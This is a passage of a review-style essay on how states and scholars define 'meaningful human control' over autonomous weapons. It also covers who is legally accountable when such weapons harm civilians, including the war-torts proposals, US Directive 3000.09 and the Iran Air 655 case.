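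### Four lists of conditions

Several organisations tried to make the phrase more precise by listing conditions. Crootof compares four of their attempts.

Asaro's organisation, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, published the strictest list of requirements in 2014. Whoever directs an attack needs "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack, and has to be able to respond if anything there has changed since the planning. The list also requires "active cognitive participation" in the attack, with enough time to deliberate, a standard Crootof borrowed for her definition. It must also be possible to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

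In 2015, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's review of the literature. They give three conditions for meaningful human control: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully; and the weapon has been designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control it effectively. None of these conditions covers calling off an attack.

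In 2016, Article 36 called for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with the potential for timely intervention, and accountability "to a certain standard". The same year, the Red Cross asked for strict limits on the weapon's task, its targets, its surroundings, and where and when it operates. It also asked that people be able to oversee the weapon and deactivate it if necessary. The Red Cross's list mostly restricts where and how an army may use a machine, while the robot arms control committee's is mostly about what goes on in the operator's mind.

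The organisations did not apply their lists to the weapons in this table, so the answers are only what the wording most naturally implies.

| List | Phalanx firing by itself at missiles over empty sea | Harpy searching a small wood for ten minutes | Armed robot sent out for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms control committee, 2014 | No, because nobody has time to deliberate | No, because nobody considers the particular radar | No |
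| CNAS, 2015 | Yes | Yes, if the officer knows enough about the wood | No, because nobody could know enough to ensure legality |
| Article 36, 2016 | Probably, if the crew can override it | Doubtful, because nobody judges the particular radar | No |
| Red Cross, 2016 | Yes | Yes, if someone can call it off | No |

All four lists exclude the month-long mission. They also rule out State Z's view that programming is enough by itself, because each requires people to know or do something when they use the weapon. The lists therefore exclude more than the phrase "meaningful human control" did on its own. They differ most on the Harpy.

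Crootof thinks lists like these improve the debate but don't end it. States that accepted the CNAS conditions would probably still argue about what counts as an "informed" decision or "sufficient" information. She notes that a well-trained person who monitors and approves everything a weapon does is clearly in control, while an untrained person who pushes a button whenever a red light comes on clearly is not, and will probably be blamed if something goes wrong. Many cases fall between these two, including cyber defence, where attacks happen so fast that waiting for a person to approve each response would be dangerous.

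### What vagueness is good for

In the same 2016 article, Crootof argues that the phrase's imprecision may be its strength. International law depends on the consent of states, and they often find it easier to agree on a vague principle before working out the details. For example, they agreed that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and the death penalty. Vague terms also suit new technology because they can forbid the extremes immediately and still allow the rules to adapt.

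Crootof suggests adding a rule against weapons that nobody can meaningfully control, modeled on the two existing rules against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause superfluous injury. The existing rules are clear at the extremes but leave room for good-faith disagreement in between. When campaigners said that antipersonnel mines were inherently indiscriminate, for instance, the United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a while, were not. Governments would apply the proposed rule when they review new weapons, and their decisions would gradually give "meaningful human control" a definite meaning.

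The landmine example also illustrates the limits of this approach. State practice did not settle whether the old rule covered landmines. Campaigners won a ban through a separate treaty that names the weapon, and the United States never joined it. If meaningful human control develops in the same way, State X and State Z could apply it in their reviews for decades, reach opposite results and both claim to comply. Governments also keep many of these reviews secret, so other states would have trouble learning from them or objecting.

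Still, a rule that everyone interprets differently may be better than no rule. State Z would at least have to show that its programmers could predict what the weapon would do, which could be hard if the weapon learned from examples.

### The floor

Crootof accepts vagueness in the term "meaningful human control" only if its meaning stays consistent with what she calls an interpretive floor, the rules of distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions. Human control will often help people follow these rules, since an operator who controls an attack closely can take more precautions. But if an interpretation of "control" conflicts with the rules, she thinks the rules must take priority. She would reject any definition that prioritizes control "at the cost of increased risk to soldiers and civilians".

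Crootof's main example of such a definition is the International Committee for Robot Arms Control's list of requirements, which she had already criticised in 2015 for ruling out weapons already in use. She now quotes Horowitz and Scharre, who point out that people have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult and have never been able to call back a thrown rock. Requiring active thought about each shot would also endanger the people that fast defensive guns protect.

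Crootof's floor is broader than the three rules she builds it from. None of them gives an attacking army a right to keep its own soldiers safe, though the risk to those soldiers matters indirectly, for example when lawyers ask which precautions are feasible. By including soldiers in her floor, Crootof adds a reasonable policy judgement. But a supporter of strict control could accept all three rules and still think soldiers should run some extra risk to keep humans in charge.

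States have also accepted rules that can lead to more deaths. The ban on blinding lasers, for instance, forbids a weapon that might leave an enemy soldier alive when a rifle would kill him. Crootof can reply that governments adopted that ban openly and in specific terms, whereas a strict reading of "meaningful human control" would create a similar risk through a vague phrase that states accepted for other reasons. This is a good reply, but it means that the floor only guides how lawyers read a vague standard and cannot stop states from writing a strict one.

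### The munition and the bomber

Crootof imagines a commander who can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a bomber with a human pilot. She thinks the munition is often far better for both sides. It keeps the attacker's troops at a distance, and its accuracy lets it use less explosive, so it is less likely to kill people nearby.

Suppose the target is an enemy headquarters in a small town. The bomber drops unguided bombs from above the town, and the munition flies there from a launcher 300 kilometres away. The third column adds an option Crootof does not discuss, a munition that sends video to an operator who can divert it into a field.

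| Expected deaths per 100 attacks (invented figures) | Piloted bomber | Guided munition | Guided munition with video link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aircrew | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Civilians killed by misses or a wide blast | 48 | 12 | 12 |
| Civilians who arrived after the planning | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 20 | 14 |

The robot arms control committee's first condition is full awareness of the target area and an ability to react to changes. The bomber's crew can see that a bus has stopped outside the headquarters. At night or from a great height they will hardly have "full" awareness, but they come closer to it than the commander who launches the munition, who relies on photographs from that morning. The second condition is time to deliberate. The munition's commander meets it better, if anything, because he has had all morning and is not under fire. The third is a means of aborting the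 attack. The crew can turn back until they release the bombs, but nobody can stop the ordinary munition after launch.

The munition therefore fails two of the three conditions, while the bomber roughly meets all of them until it drops its bombs. An army that followed these conditions would send the bomber, and 33 more people would die. Crootof's floor is meant to prevent this kind of result.

The video link weakens her example. A missile with the link meets the committee's conditions about as well as the bomber does, and it kills the fewest people because the operator can use his control to spare some of those who arrived late. Some cruise missiles already have a link of this kind. Control and safety conflict only when an army cannot use one, perhaps because the enemy is jamming it or because the better missile costs too much.

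The commander could also decide not to attack. If the rules on control exclude the munition, and the bomber would kill so many civilians that its attack would be disproportionate, the commander cannot lawfully attack at all. Strict conditions would then save the 20 people whom the munition would have killed, at least until the headquarters organises an attack of its own. Crootof's comparison assumes that the attack will happen either way, which is often but not always true in war.

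### If control is owed to the target

The munition in Crootof's example is consistent with Asaro's principle, because a person decided to attack this particular headquarters and the munition only carries out that decision. Her example is an objection to his committee's list, which is stricter than his 2012 article. To test the principle, we have to keep the casualty figures the same but replace the munition with a weapon that searches the town for headquarters and picks one.

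Asaro could then argue that an attacker owes human control to the people he is trying to kill. A hospital might save more patients if its surgeons could operate without asking for consent, but we usually think they must still ask, because patients have a right to be asked and the purpose of asking is not just to improve survival rates. If soldiers likewise have a right that a human being decides whether to kill them, an army cannot override it just because a machine would kill fewer people overall. Amoroso and Tamburrini defend a similar view when they say that humans must keep the role of "moral agency enactor", meaning roughly that a moral agent has to make the decision to kill. They connect this role with human dignity.

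Crootof and Asaro therefore disagree about whether human control matters only because it prevents harm. If it does, a form of control that increases harm defeats its purpose, and Crootof's floor is right. But if attackers owe human control to their targets, an army cannot justify doing without it by citing casualty figures.

The idea of a debt to the target has two difficulties. First, the attacker owes control to the officers in the headquarters, but the people harmed by honoring that debt are mostly the civilians next door, 30 more of whom die if the army sends the bomber. It is hard to see why they should die to protect somebody else's right. Second, targets might waive the right to human control, as a patient can waive the right to be asked. If we could poll the town beforehand, most people would surely choose the more accurate weapon, and many of the officers might too. Asaro would need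 to say that nobody can waive this right, or that armies may not assume that anyone has.

Asaro might instead say that a commander should first exclude every weapon that lacks human control and then choose the least harmful of those left, or use none. This position is at least consistent, and most people think about torture the same way. Crootof doubts that delegating a killing to a machine is wrong in the way torture is.

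Amoroso and Tamburrini look for a compromise. They reject standards that demand the same control over every weapon. They want humans to serve as moral agents, as a fail-safe when the machine goes wrong, and as an "accountability attractor", someone who can answer for the result. Crootof, however, denies that control would close the accountability gap. Under their proposal, a high level of control would be the default, and states could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, probably including the Phalanx. This would remove most of the absurd consequences that Crootof finds in the committee's list, but the exceptions would need the consensus that states have so far lacked.

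### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven based their account of meaningful human control on a theory of when people control their own actions, rather than on what an operator sees or how much time he has. The theory, by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, says roughly that a person is in control if what moves him to act responds to reasons and is his own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended it to systems made up of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions.

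They call the first condition tracking. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander has a good reason to spare a radar when a bus is next to it, the weapon should behave differently when a bus is there. A Harpy detects only radar signals, so it fails this condition on a busy road. It may pass in a wood where the only people are soldiers, because the presence of an enemy radar is nearly the only thing that matters there.

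The other condition, tracing, requires that people be able to trace what the system does back to at least one person who designed or uses it. That person must be able to understand both what the system can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. An air force that gives a complicated weapon to a lieutenant with two days' training may fail this condition, even if the lieutenant approves every shot.

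On this account, a person in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. The account also changes the comparison between the munition and the bomber, because it makes accuracy part of control. The commander's reasons are to destroy the headquarters and spare the house beside it, and a bomb that often lands on the house does not track those reasons well, however carefully the pilot was looking. This removes much of the conflict that worries Crootof. The ordinary munition would still have a defect, since it cannot respond to the bus.

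Asaro could not accept tracking and tracing as sufficient. A perfected version of Arkin's robot would hold fire whenever its commander would have had reason to. If the commander also understood the robot and accepted responsibility for it, both conditions would be met, even though no human had decided to kill the particular person it shot. Asaro would say that the commander controlled the weapon but did not make the decision to kill.

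The tracking condition is also hard to test in advance, because nobody can list every reason a commander might have not to fire. Engineers can check that a weapon reacts to buses, but not that it would react to everything a decent person would notice. This suggests using autonomous weapons only in places where few such reasons are likely to arise, which is close to what the Red Cross recommends.

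### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" instead of "meaningful human control". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise those levels of judgment. The department first issued the directive in 2012. A US government paper of 2018, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Article 36 avoided the word because of this flexibility.

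"Judgment" is also weaker than "control". According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive does not require anyone to control a weapon manually, but it does require broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. An officer who studies a wood and then launches a Harpy has exercised judgment in this sense. The requirement also applies to the weapon's design, which must allow people to exercise judgment. A separate paragraph requires those who use the weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

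The directive is more specific about engineering and procedure. Testers must check that a weapon works against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attacks within a time and an area that fit what the commander and operator intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. These requirements resemble the CNAS list much more than the robot arms control committee's. Horowitz, who co-wrote the CNAS list, was later responsible for revising the directive, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

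In practice, senior officials decide what is appropriate. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive it. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". Some weapons are exempt, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that fire at objects to defend ships, bases or vehicles against attack. A supervised Phalanx shooting at missiles would therefore not need the senior review, but a new American equivalent of the Harpy would. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

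The 2023 revision changed little of this. Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the revision kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon but dropped the word "human" before "operator". The omission has no effect because the directive defines an operator as a person.

Officials often describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". But CSIS pointed out that the 2012 version neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, and that the phrase never appears in the department's policy. The targeting doctrine Bloomberg reviewed warned that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

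### The American standard in 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. By law, the secretary of defense must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days.

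The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the military's use of AI, but it also requires the systems the forces adopt to be "controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". This definition does not guarantee anyone a veto, even though it sounds like State Y's position. An army can meet it by monitoring outcomes and correcting a system after it has attacked the wrong people.

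A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a hurried update. He asked how the department would reduce them if the revision sped up weapons delivery, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in the draft defence bill it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what that requires. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control if something fails. They would also have to record how they selected targets and give operators enough data to monitor them. The department would have to record failures and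 near misses.

The draft would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel actually exercise judgement, whereas the directive requires only that weapons allow them to do so. This requirement and the power to intervene would together bring American law close to State Y, at least on paper. The draft would not satisfy State X, because nobody would have to approve each attack. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. In October 2026 the final bill was not yet settled, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

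Others want to change the directive's definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that an update would be enough. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a larger change: treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. This could strengthen human control, because reviewers would have to examine the software that finds targets as well as the drone that hits them. But it could also weaken control by letting an army point to a human decision anywhere in a long chain and say that people had exercised judgement over "the weapon".

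### Command, roles and the end of the loop

Some recent proposals would refine or replace the concept of meaningful human control. The UN expert group has moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, keeps the idea of meaningful human control but thinks that most policy proposals rely on it without distinguishing the ways people can exercise control. She calls for a careful taxonomy so that policymakers can write rules that someone can act on. A tester who finds that a drone confuses ambulances with trucks, an officer who keeps the drone away from a hospital and an operator who diverts it at the last moment all control what it hits, but they need different information, so a rule written for the operator will not help the tester.

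*Meaningful Human Command* proposes replacing control with command. It argues that "control" implies fairly simple machines and people who micromanage them, and that this stops armies from getting the full benefit of more autonomous ones. Its model is mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the result he wants and the risks he will accept, and leaves his subordinates to decide how to achieve that result. Many Western armies say they work this way.

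This is a fair description of where the technology is taking armies, but it is more open to Asaro's objections than most of his opponents' arguments are. Arkin's side could treat the robot as a mere weapon, but under mission command the subordinate receives authority and a duty to use initiative. That works because commanders trust their subordinates and can hold them responsible, which Asaro thinks is impossible with a machine. *Meaningful Human Command* partly recognises this difficulty. It compares the principles of mission command with what machines can do, and marks several of them "Yes and No".

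By contrast, DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should adopt meaningful human control as its standard for using AI in targeting. DiNapoli, a lawyer in the US Army, thinks the department should stop talking about humans in or on the loop, because which term applies depends on where one draws the loop. He gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the car in front. The driver is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but merely on the loop if it covers only the car's speed. Similarly, when a fighter pilot tells an unmanned aircraft flying alongside which "play" to run, officials could describe the pilot as either in or on the loop.

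He also objects that the loop sets no standard for how good the human's involvement has to be, and that it draws attention away from people who shaped the system earlier. It encourages policymakers to "slap a human in" the process, a phrase he takes from a 2023 article Crootof co-wrote. Including a human does not establish that the human really decides anything.

DiNapoli thinks the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control in effect, though in a disjointed way, so adopting the standard would fit current practice. That is plausible if the standard resembles the CNAS list. Under the International Committee for Robot Arms Control's list, the navy would have to stop letting the Phalanx fire by itself, and the army would have to give up most of its artillery, because nobody can stop a shell after firing it.

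## Who answers for unlawful harm, 2007–2026

One reason to want a person in control of a weapon is that somebody can then answer for what it does. This concern is separate from Asaro's principle, because someone could accept letting a machine choose whom to kill and still object that nobody would be responsible when it killed the wrong people.

### Nobody to blame

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths. His main reason is respect. He writes that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them without anyone accepting responsibility, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He adds that if nobody could identify those responsible, war crimes prosecutions would become pointless, with disastrous effects on how armies fight.

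He imagines an aircraft, run by sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It detects that they want to surrender but kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after they leave home.

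The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since armies already hold officers responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But unlike a shell, the aircraft makes choices, and if the officer's orders influence those choices without determining them, Sparrow thinks it eventually becomes unfair to blame the officer for them.

That leaves the machine as the one to hold responsible. To punish it, we would have to make it suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. A machine capable of such suffering would be a moral person. Its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war instead of people.

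Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes choices that his commander does not fully control, but he is too young to bear full responsibility for them. An army could declare the officer responsible for whatever the machine does, but this would be unfair to the officer, and holding nobody responsible would be unfair to the dead. Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical.

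Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that act on something like reasons of their own, a narrower group than his paper's title suggests. He treats the autonomous weapons of 2007, including a planned American munition that would search 33 square miles for targets, like other long-range weapons that sometimes go astray. On this view, a Harpy that destroys a civilian radar has gone astray, and whoever launched it is responsible.

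Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept this responsibility in advance. They call this a "blank check", which a defence minister might sign before the aircraft takes off. The minister could hardly complain of unfairness later, so this answers part of Sparrow's dilemma. But people can volunteer to bear the consequences of an act more easily than they can volunteer to be guilty of it. A man cannot become guilty of his brother's murders by agreeing to be, even though he can agree to pay his brother's debts.

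In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke divides responsibility across the military chain of command. If a tester hid a fault and a general ignored the complaints about it, each can answer for part of the result. People usually assign blame for accidents in large organisations this way, which suggests that Sparrow's search for one culprit is too narrow. However, this approach doesn't help if everyone did their job properly, because there is then no fault to divide.

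*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument as resting on an incoherent idea. In the aircraft example, Sparrow needs the aircraft's choices to be real enough to relieve humans of responsibility, but not so real that the aircraft itself is responsible. A child soldier does occupy such a middle position, but a child already has a mind and some understanding of right and wrong. Until machines have something similar, it seems more natural to hold an officer responsible for releasing a weapon he cannot predict, though that does not settle whether he has committed a crime.

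### When no one acted wilfully

The legal problem arises whether or not machines can really choose. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) imagines an unmanned vessel that patrols a set area and torpedoes anything it identifies as an enemy warship. In her example, the vessel sinks a cruise ship. Suppose that engineers had tested it for months, that the officer who launched it was well trained, and that the navy had warned civilian ships to stay away. Suppose also that the cruise ship had lost power in a storm and drifted into the area, where the software mistook it for a frigate.

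She calls this the "hard case". In the easy cases, somebody programs a weapon to kill civilians, or releases one in a city knowing that it cannot tell civilians from soldiers, and courts can convict that person under existing law. But she thinks hard cases are inevitable. She bases this on "normal accident" theory, which holds that complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another will eventually fail, even in careful industries. In war, the enemy also tries to make them fail.

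Only someone who acts wilfully commits a war crime, and tribunals have usually taken this to mean acting intentionally or recklessly. A reckless person knows about a risk and accepts it. Negligence is normally not enough, even if a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk and guarded against it. The operator who launched the vessel neither wanted to sink a cruise ship nor thought it at all likely, so she has committed no war crime.

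Her commander might be liable under command responsibility. That doctrine applies to a superior who has effective control over a subordinate, knows or has reason to know of the subordinate's crime, and fails to prevent or punish it. But the vessel has no intentions, so it has committed no crime. Nobody can punish it, and it may attack too fast for anyone to intervene. "Reason to know" also requires information alarming enough to justify an inquiry, and a good test record contains no such information.

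The programmers and the manufacturer are criminally liable only if they wilfully contributed to the violation, and an undetected bug does not meet that test. A civil claim against the manufacturer is not much more promising. Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that the American military could sue a supplier over a bad product, but that "you don't really have liability in war". He contrasted this with self-driving cars, where companies such as Volvo intend to accept full responsibility for accidents.

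A state's responsibility does not depend on anyone's guilt. A state must already make full reparation for serious violations of humanitarian law that are attributable to it, and Crootof thinks a weapon's actions are attributable to the state that fields it. But it is hard to make a state pay. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have consented, and in 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted its jurisdiction in general. The United States, Russia, China and France had not.

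Some scholars think this makes talk of an accountability gap misleading. *Accountability*, a chapter in a book on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, denies that autonomy creates a gap that would make the law ineffective, and discusses state responsibility first. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, accepts that some military AI makes individual responsibility harder to establish, and addresses the problem through state responsibility. Both disagree with Crootof less than they seem to, since she also thinks the state is liable in principle.

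### Whether control would supply a culprit

In April 2015, Human Rights Watch (2015) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Mind the Gap*, which reached much the same conclusion as Crootof a year before she did. It warned that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability. Crootof takes several of her points about command responsibility from it, including the question of whether one robot's past crime would put a commander on notice about every robot of the same model.

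They disagree about the remedy. Human Rights Watch insists on personal accountability because punishing an individual deters others, gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned, and helps prevent people from blaming a whole nation. It also points out that humanitarian law requires personal accountability for grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions. Campaigners therefore see the gap as a reason to ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control, so that a person is responsible for every attack.

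Crootof replies that control would make it clear who was in charge of a weapon but would not make that person guilty. A well-trained operator can make an informed decision to use a well-tested weapon, and the weapon can still do something that nobody foresaw. A court could not convict an operator who had not acted wilfully. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, she had also denied that a weapon's legality depends on whether anyone can be held accountable for it.

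Crootof is right about the hard case, but human control would probably make such cases rarer. An operator watching the vessel's camera feed might have seen the cruise ship's lit windows and called off the attack. If the operator had seen them and done nothing, a court could convict her. Control would also give Sparrow much of what he wants, because relatives could learn who decided to attack and why, even if that person had made an honest mistake.

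Human soldiers make honest mistakes too. A gunner who shells the wrong house after careful checks has committed no war crime, and few people think armies should give up artillery as a result. An accountability gap can justify banning autonomous weapons in particular only if these weapons make the gap larger or different in kind.

### A tort instead of a crime

A common proposal would close the gap by making negligence a crime when autonomous weapons are involved. The military lawyer Geoffrey Corn, for instance, would hold officials responsible for failures they should have foreseen when they procured a weapon. Crootof objects that fatal accidents are so common in war that if negligence were a war crime, "every commander would be a war criminal". She argues that prosecutors would have to charge a few commanders for political reasons or charge nobody, and that war crimes would lose their stigma.

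Crootof prefers tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation. She quotes the legal scholar John Coffee's observation that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits". The law should forbid genocide outright because no amount of it is acceptable, but societies tolerate some factory accidents because factories are useful, and tort law makes the owners pay for those accidents. Tort law grew quickly during the Industrial Revolution, when machines began accidentally injuring large numbers of strangers. She thinks autonomous weapons create the same problem in war.

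Crootof defines a war tort as a serious violation of international humanitarian law that gives rise to state responsibility. One act can be both a war tort and a war crime, so paying compensation would not protect a guilty officer from prosecution. Under her proposal, the state that fields the weapon would pay, because it can afford to and because it decides which weapons to buy and how to use them.

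Crootof wants states to be strictly liable for the harm autonomous weapons cause, meaning that the state pays even if nobody was careless. Victims could hardly prove carelessness in a program with millions of lines of code. Strict liability also gives the state a reason to consider how often it uses a weapon as well as how carefully. Suppose a state launches 1,000 loitering munitions in a year and, despite every reasonable precaution, they kill ten civilians. If it is liable only for negligence, it owes nothing. Under strict liability, with compensation of $500,000 per death, it owes $5 million, or $5,000 per launch, which gives it some reason not to fire at minor targets. The state could still defend itself by proving that a victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

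Crootof would write the rules into a protocol to a broader treaty on autonomous weapons, and ideally set up a special tribunal. States may not want to sue an ally, and most victims cannot afford to sue a foreign government. She therefore proposes "International Representative Plaintiffs", independent officials who would choose cases and sue on victims' behalf, much like public prosecutors in criminal law. The treaty could also require its members to allow such claims in their own courts, which might mean giving up some of their immunity from lawsuits.

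The cruise ship example shows a weakness in the 2016 proposal. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but it still requires a serious violation of the law. If the vessel is like a soldier, it has attacked civilians, and its state must pay. If it is like a missile, lawyers will ask whether the people who launched it took feasible precautions and could reasonably expect it to hit only warships. In this example, they took those precautions and their expectation was reasonable. Crootof says the vessel's actions are attributable to the state on either analogy, but on the second there may be no violation to attribute. The state might then owe the passengers' families nothing, although they are the kind of victims she wants to help.

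### Paying for lawful harm

Crootof's later version, a 2022 article with the same main title, *War Torts*, avoids this problem. It argues that the law of armed conflict itself has "a built-in accountability gap". A civilian who loses a leg or a house in war has no individual remedy under international law, and if the attack was lawful, nobody is liable. She now proposes that states pay for both lawful and unlawful acts that harm civilians in armed conflict. *AI and the Actual IHL Accountability Gap*, which she also wrote in 2022, refers to this wider gap in its title.

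Under the new proposal, the passengers' families would not have to show that the attack broke any rule. The family next door to a headquarters could also bring a claim, even if the commander had correctly judged the deaths proportionate. A tribunal would not have to decide whether a weapon was autonomous, because the same duty would apply whether a human or a machine had chosen the target. The law professor Michael Reisman had suggested a general duty of this kind nearly twenty years before the first article.

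The wider rule is fairer to victims, who suffer the same harm whatever the weapon. But it is also a much larger demand, because it would apply to every artillery battery and air force in every war. In 2016, Crootof had described autonomous weapons as a useful test case, a limited class for which governments might accept strict liability.

In *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI*, Crootof (2024) added a proposal about what should happen before any harm occurs. She was then working at DARPA, where programme managers decide which military technologies to fund and what counts as success. They are not legally liable for these choices, and she thinks they shouldn't be, but she wants them to feel morally accountable. She also wants them to ask early on how people might misuse a technology, who would bear the risks, and what would happen if it became as common as navigation apps.

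She gives the example of URSA, a DARPA programme on urban reconnaissance with partly autonomous systems. An ethics working group recommended making the system more transparent and its interface less likely to bias the operator. The engineers welcomed this as good engineering and changed the design to give operators more information and options. The example is encouraging, but it was an easy case because the ethical advice also improved the product. Moral accountability is less certain to work when safety costs money or delays a programme, and she doesn't rely on it alone. She writes that accidents will still happen and that all harmed civilians should receive compensation.

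### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes pursued gunboats into Iranian waters after they had fired on it. According to Crootof, the ship's new Aegis system mislabelled an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, as an F-14 fighter. Aegis was in a semi-autonomous mode, and the crew authorised it to fire even though other data suggested that the aircraft was not a threat. All 290 people on board died, including 66 children.

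Within days, the United States offered to compensate the families, but it would not accept Iran's description of the attack as a crime and a massacre. Iran sued in the International Court of Justice, and the United States disputed the court's jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million. It never admitted fault, and nobody in the navy was publicly punished.

Crootof concludes that governments may object more to moral blame than to paying. If the law had clearly separated war torts from war crimes, the United States could have accepted responsibility in 1988 without calling its sailors criminals.

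Under Crootof's 2016 proposal, the families might still have had to prove negligence. Aegis counts as autonomous under her definition, but she justifies strict liability by saying that such weapons break the causal link between a human decision and the target, and on the Vincennes people made the final decision. The data the crew disregarded would have been good evidence of negligence. The families would also have had to show a serious violation, and the United States could have replied that its crew made an honest mistake during a fight. Under the 2022 proposal, the families would only have had to show that an American attack in an armed conflict killed civilians.

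Under either version, a tribunal whose authority the United States had already accepted could have spared the families much of the eight-year wait. They would also have received the money by right, with a public finding that the United States was responsible. Imprisoning anyone would still have required separate proof of a crime.

### Commanders and digital subordinates

Other lawyers still want to prosecute individuals. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" of the people who use them. They write mainly about software that recommends targets for people to approve, but the idea would also apply to the unmanned vessel. The commander's duty to train subordinates would become a duty to test and update the system, and the duty to supervise them a duty to monitor it. Courts would punish the humans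 who were at fault. A commander who should have known about a violation would be liable even if she never asked about it.

Suppose the vessel had twice mistaken a cruise ship for a warship during testing, and the admiral never read the results. A court would have trouble convicting him under the law as Crootof describes it, because no alarming information had reached him. It could convict him under Scharf and Bazzy's approach, since the information was available and he had a duty to look for it. This seems a better result, and it may not need as great a change as Crootof fears, because by her own account tribunals already judge commanders by a standard close to gross negligence.

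The analogy with a subordinate is less convincing. Command responsibility requires someone else to have committed a crime, and Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI cannot do so because it has no intentions. Courts would have to drop this requirement, which is a bigger step than adapting an existing doctrine. Scharf and Bazzy also want to treat developers and procurement officers as commanders in effect. But the doctrine exists because commanders can stop an attack and discipline their subordinates, and a programmer who finished her work two years earlier can do neither.

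They also propose accessory liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely. This fits a developer better than treating her as a commander. They reject strict liability in criminal law, where a conviction traditionally requires moral fault. Their proposals therefore cover careless and reckless people but still leave no one criminally liable when nobody was at fault. In her 2024 essay, Crootof had already called attempts to stretch command responsibility in this way "misguided and insufficient".

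*Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that errors should not be sorted into human and machine errors, because people and AI share control over an attack. The cruise ship sank because of the classifier, the navy's choice of patrol area and perhaps a badly worded warning to shipping. The article concludes that lawyers must rethink the main elements of the war crimes framework, which focuses on one person's act and state of mind.

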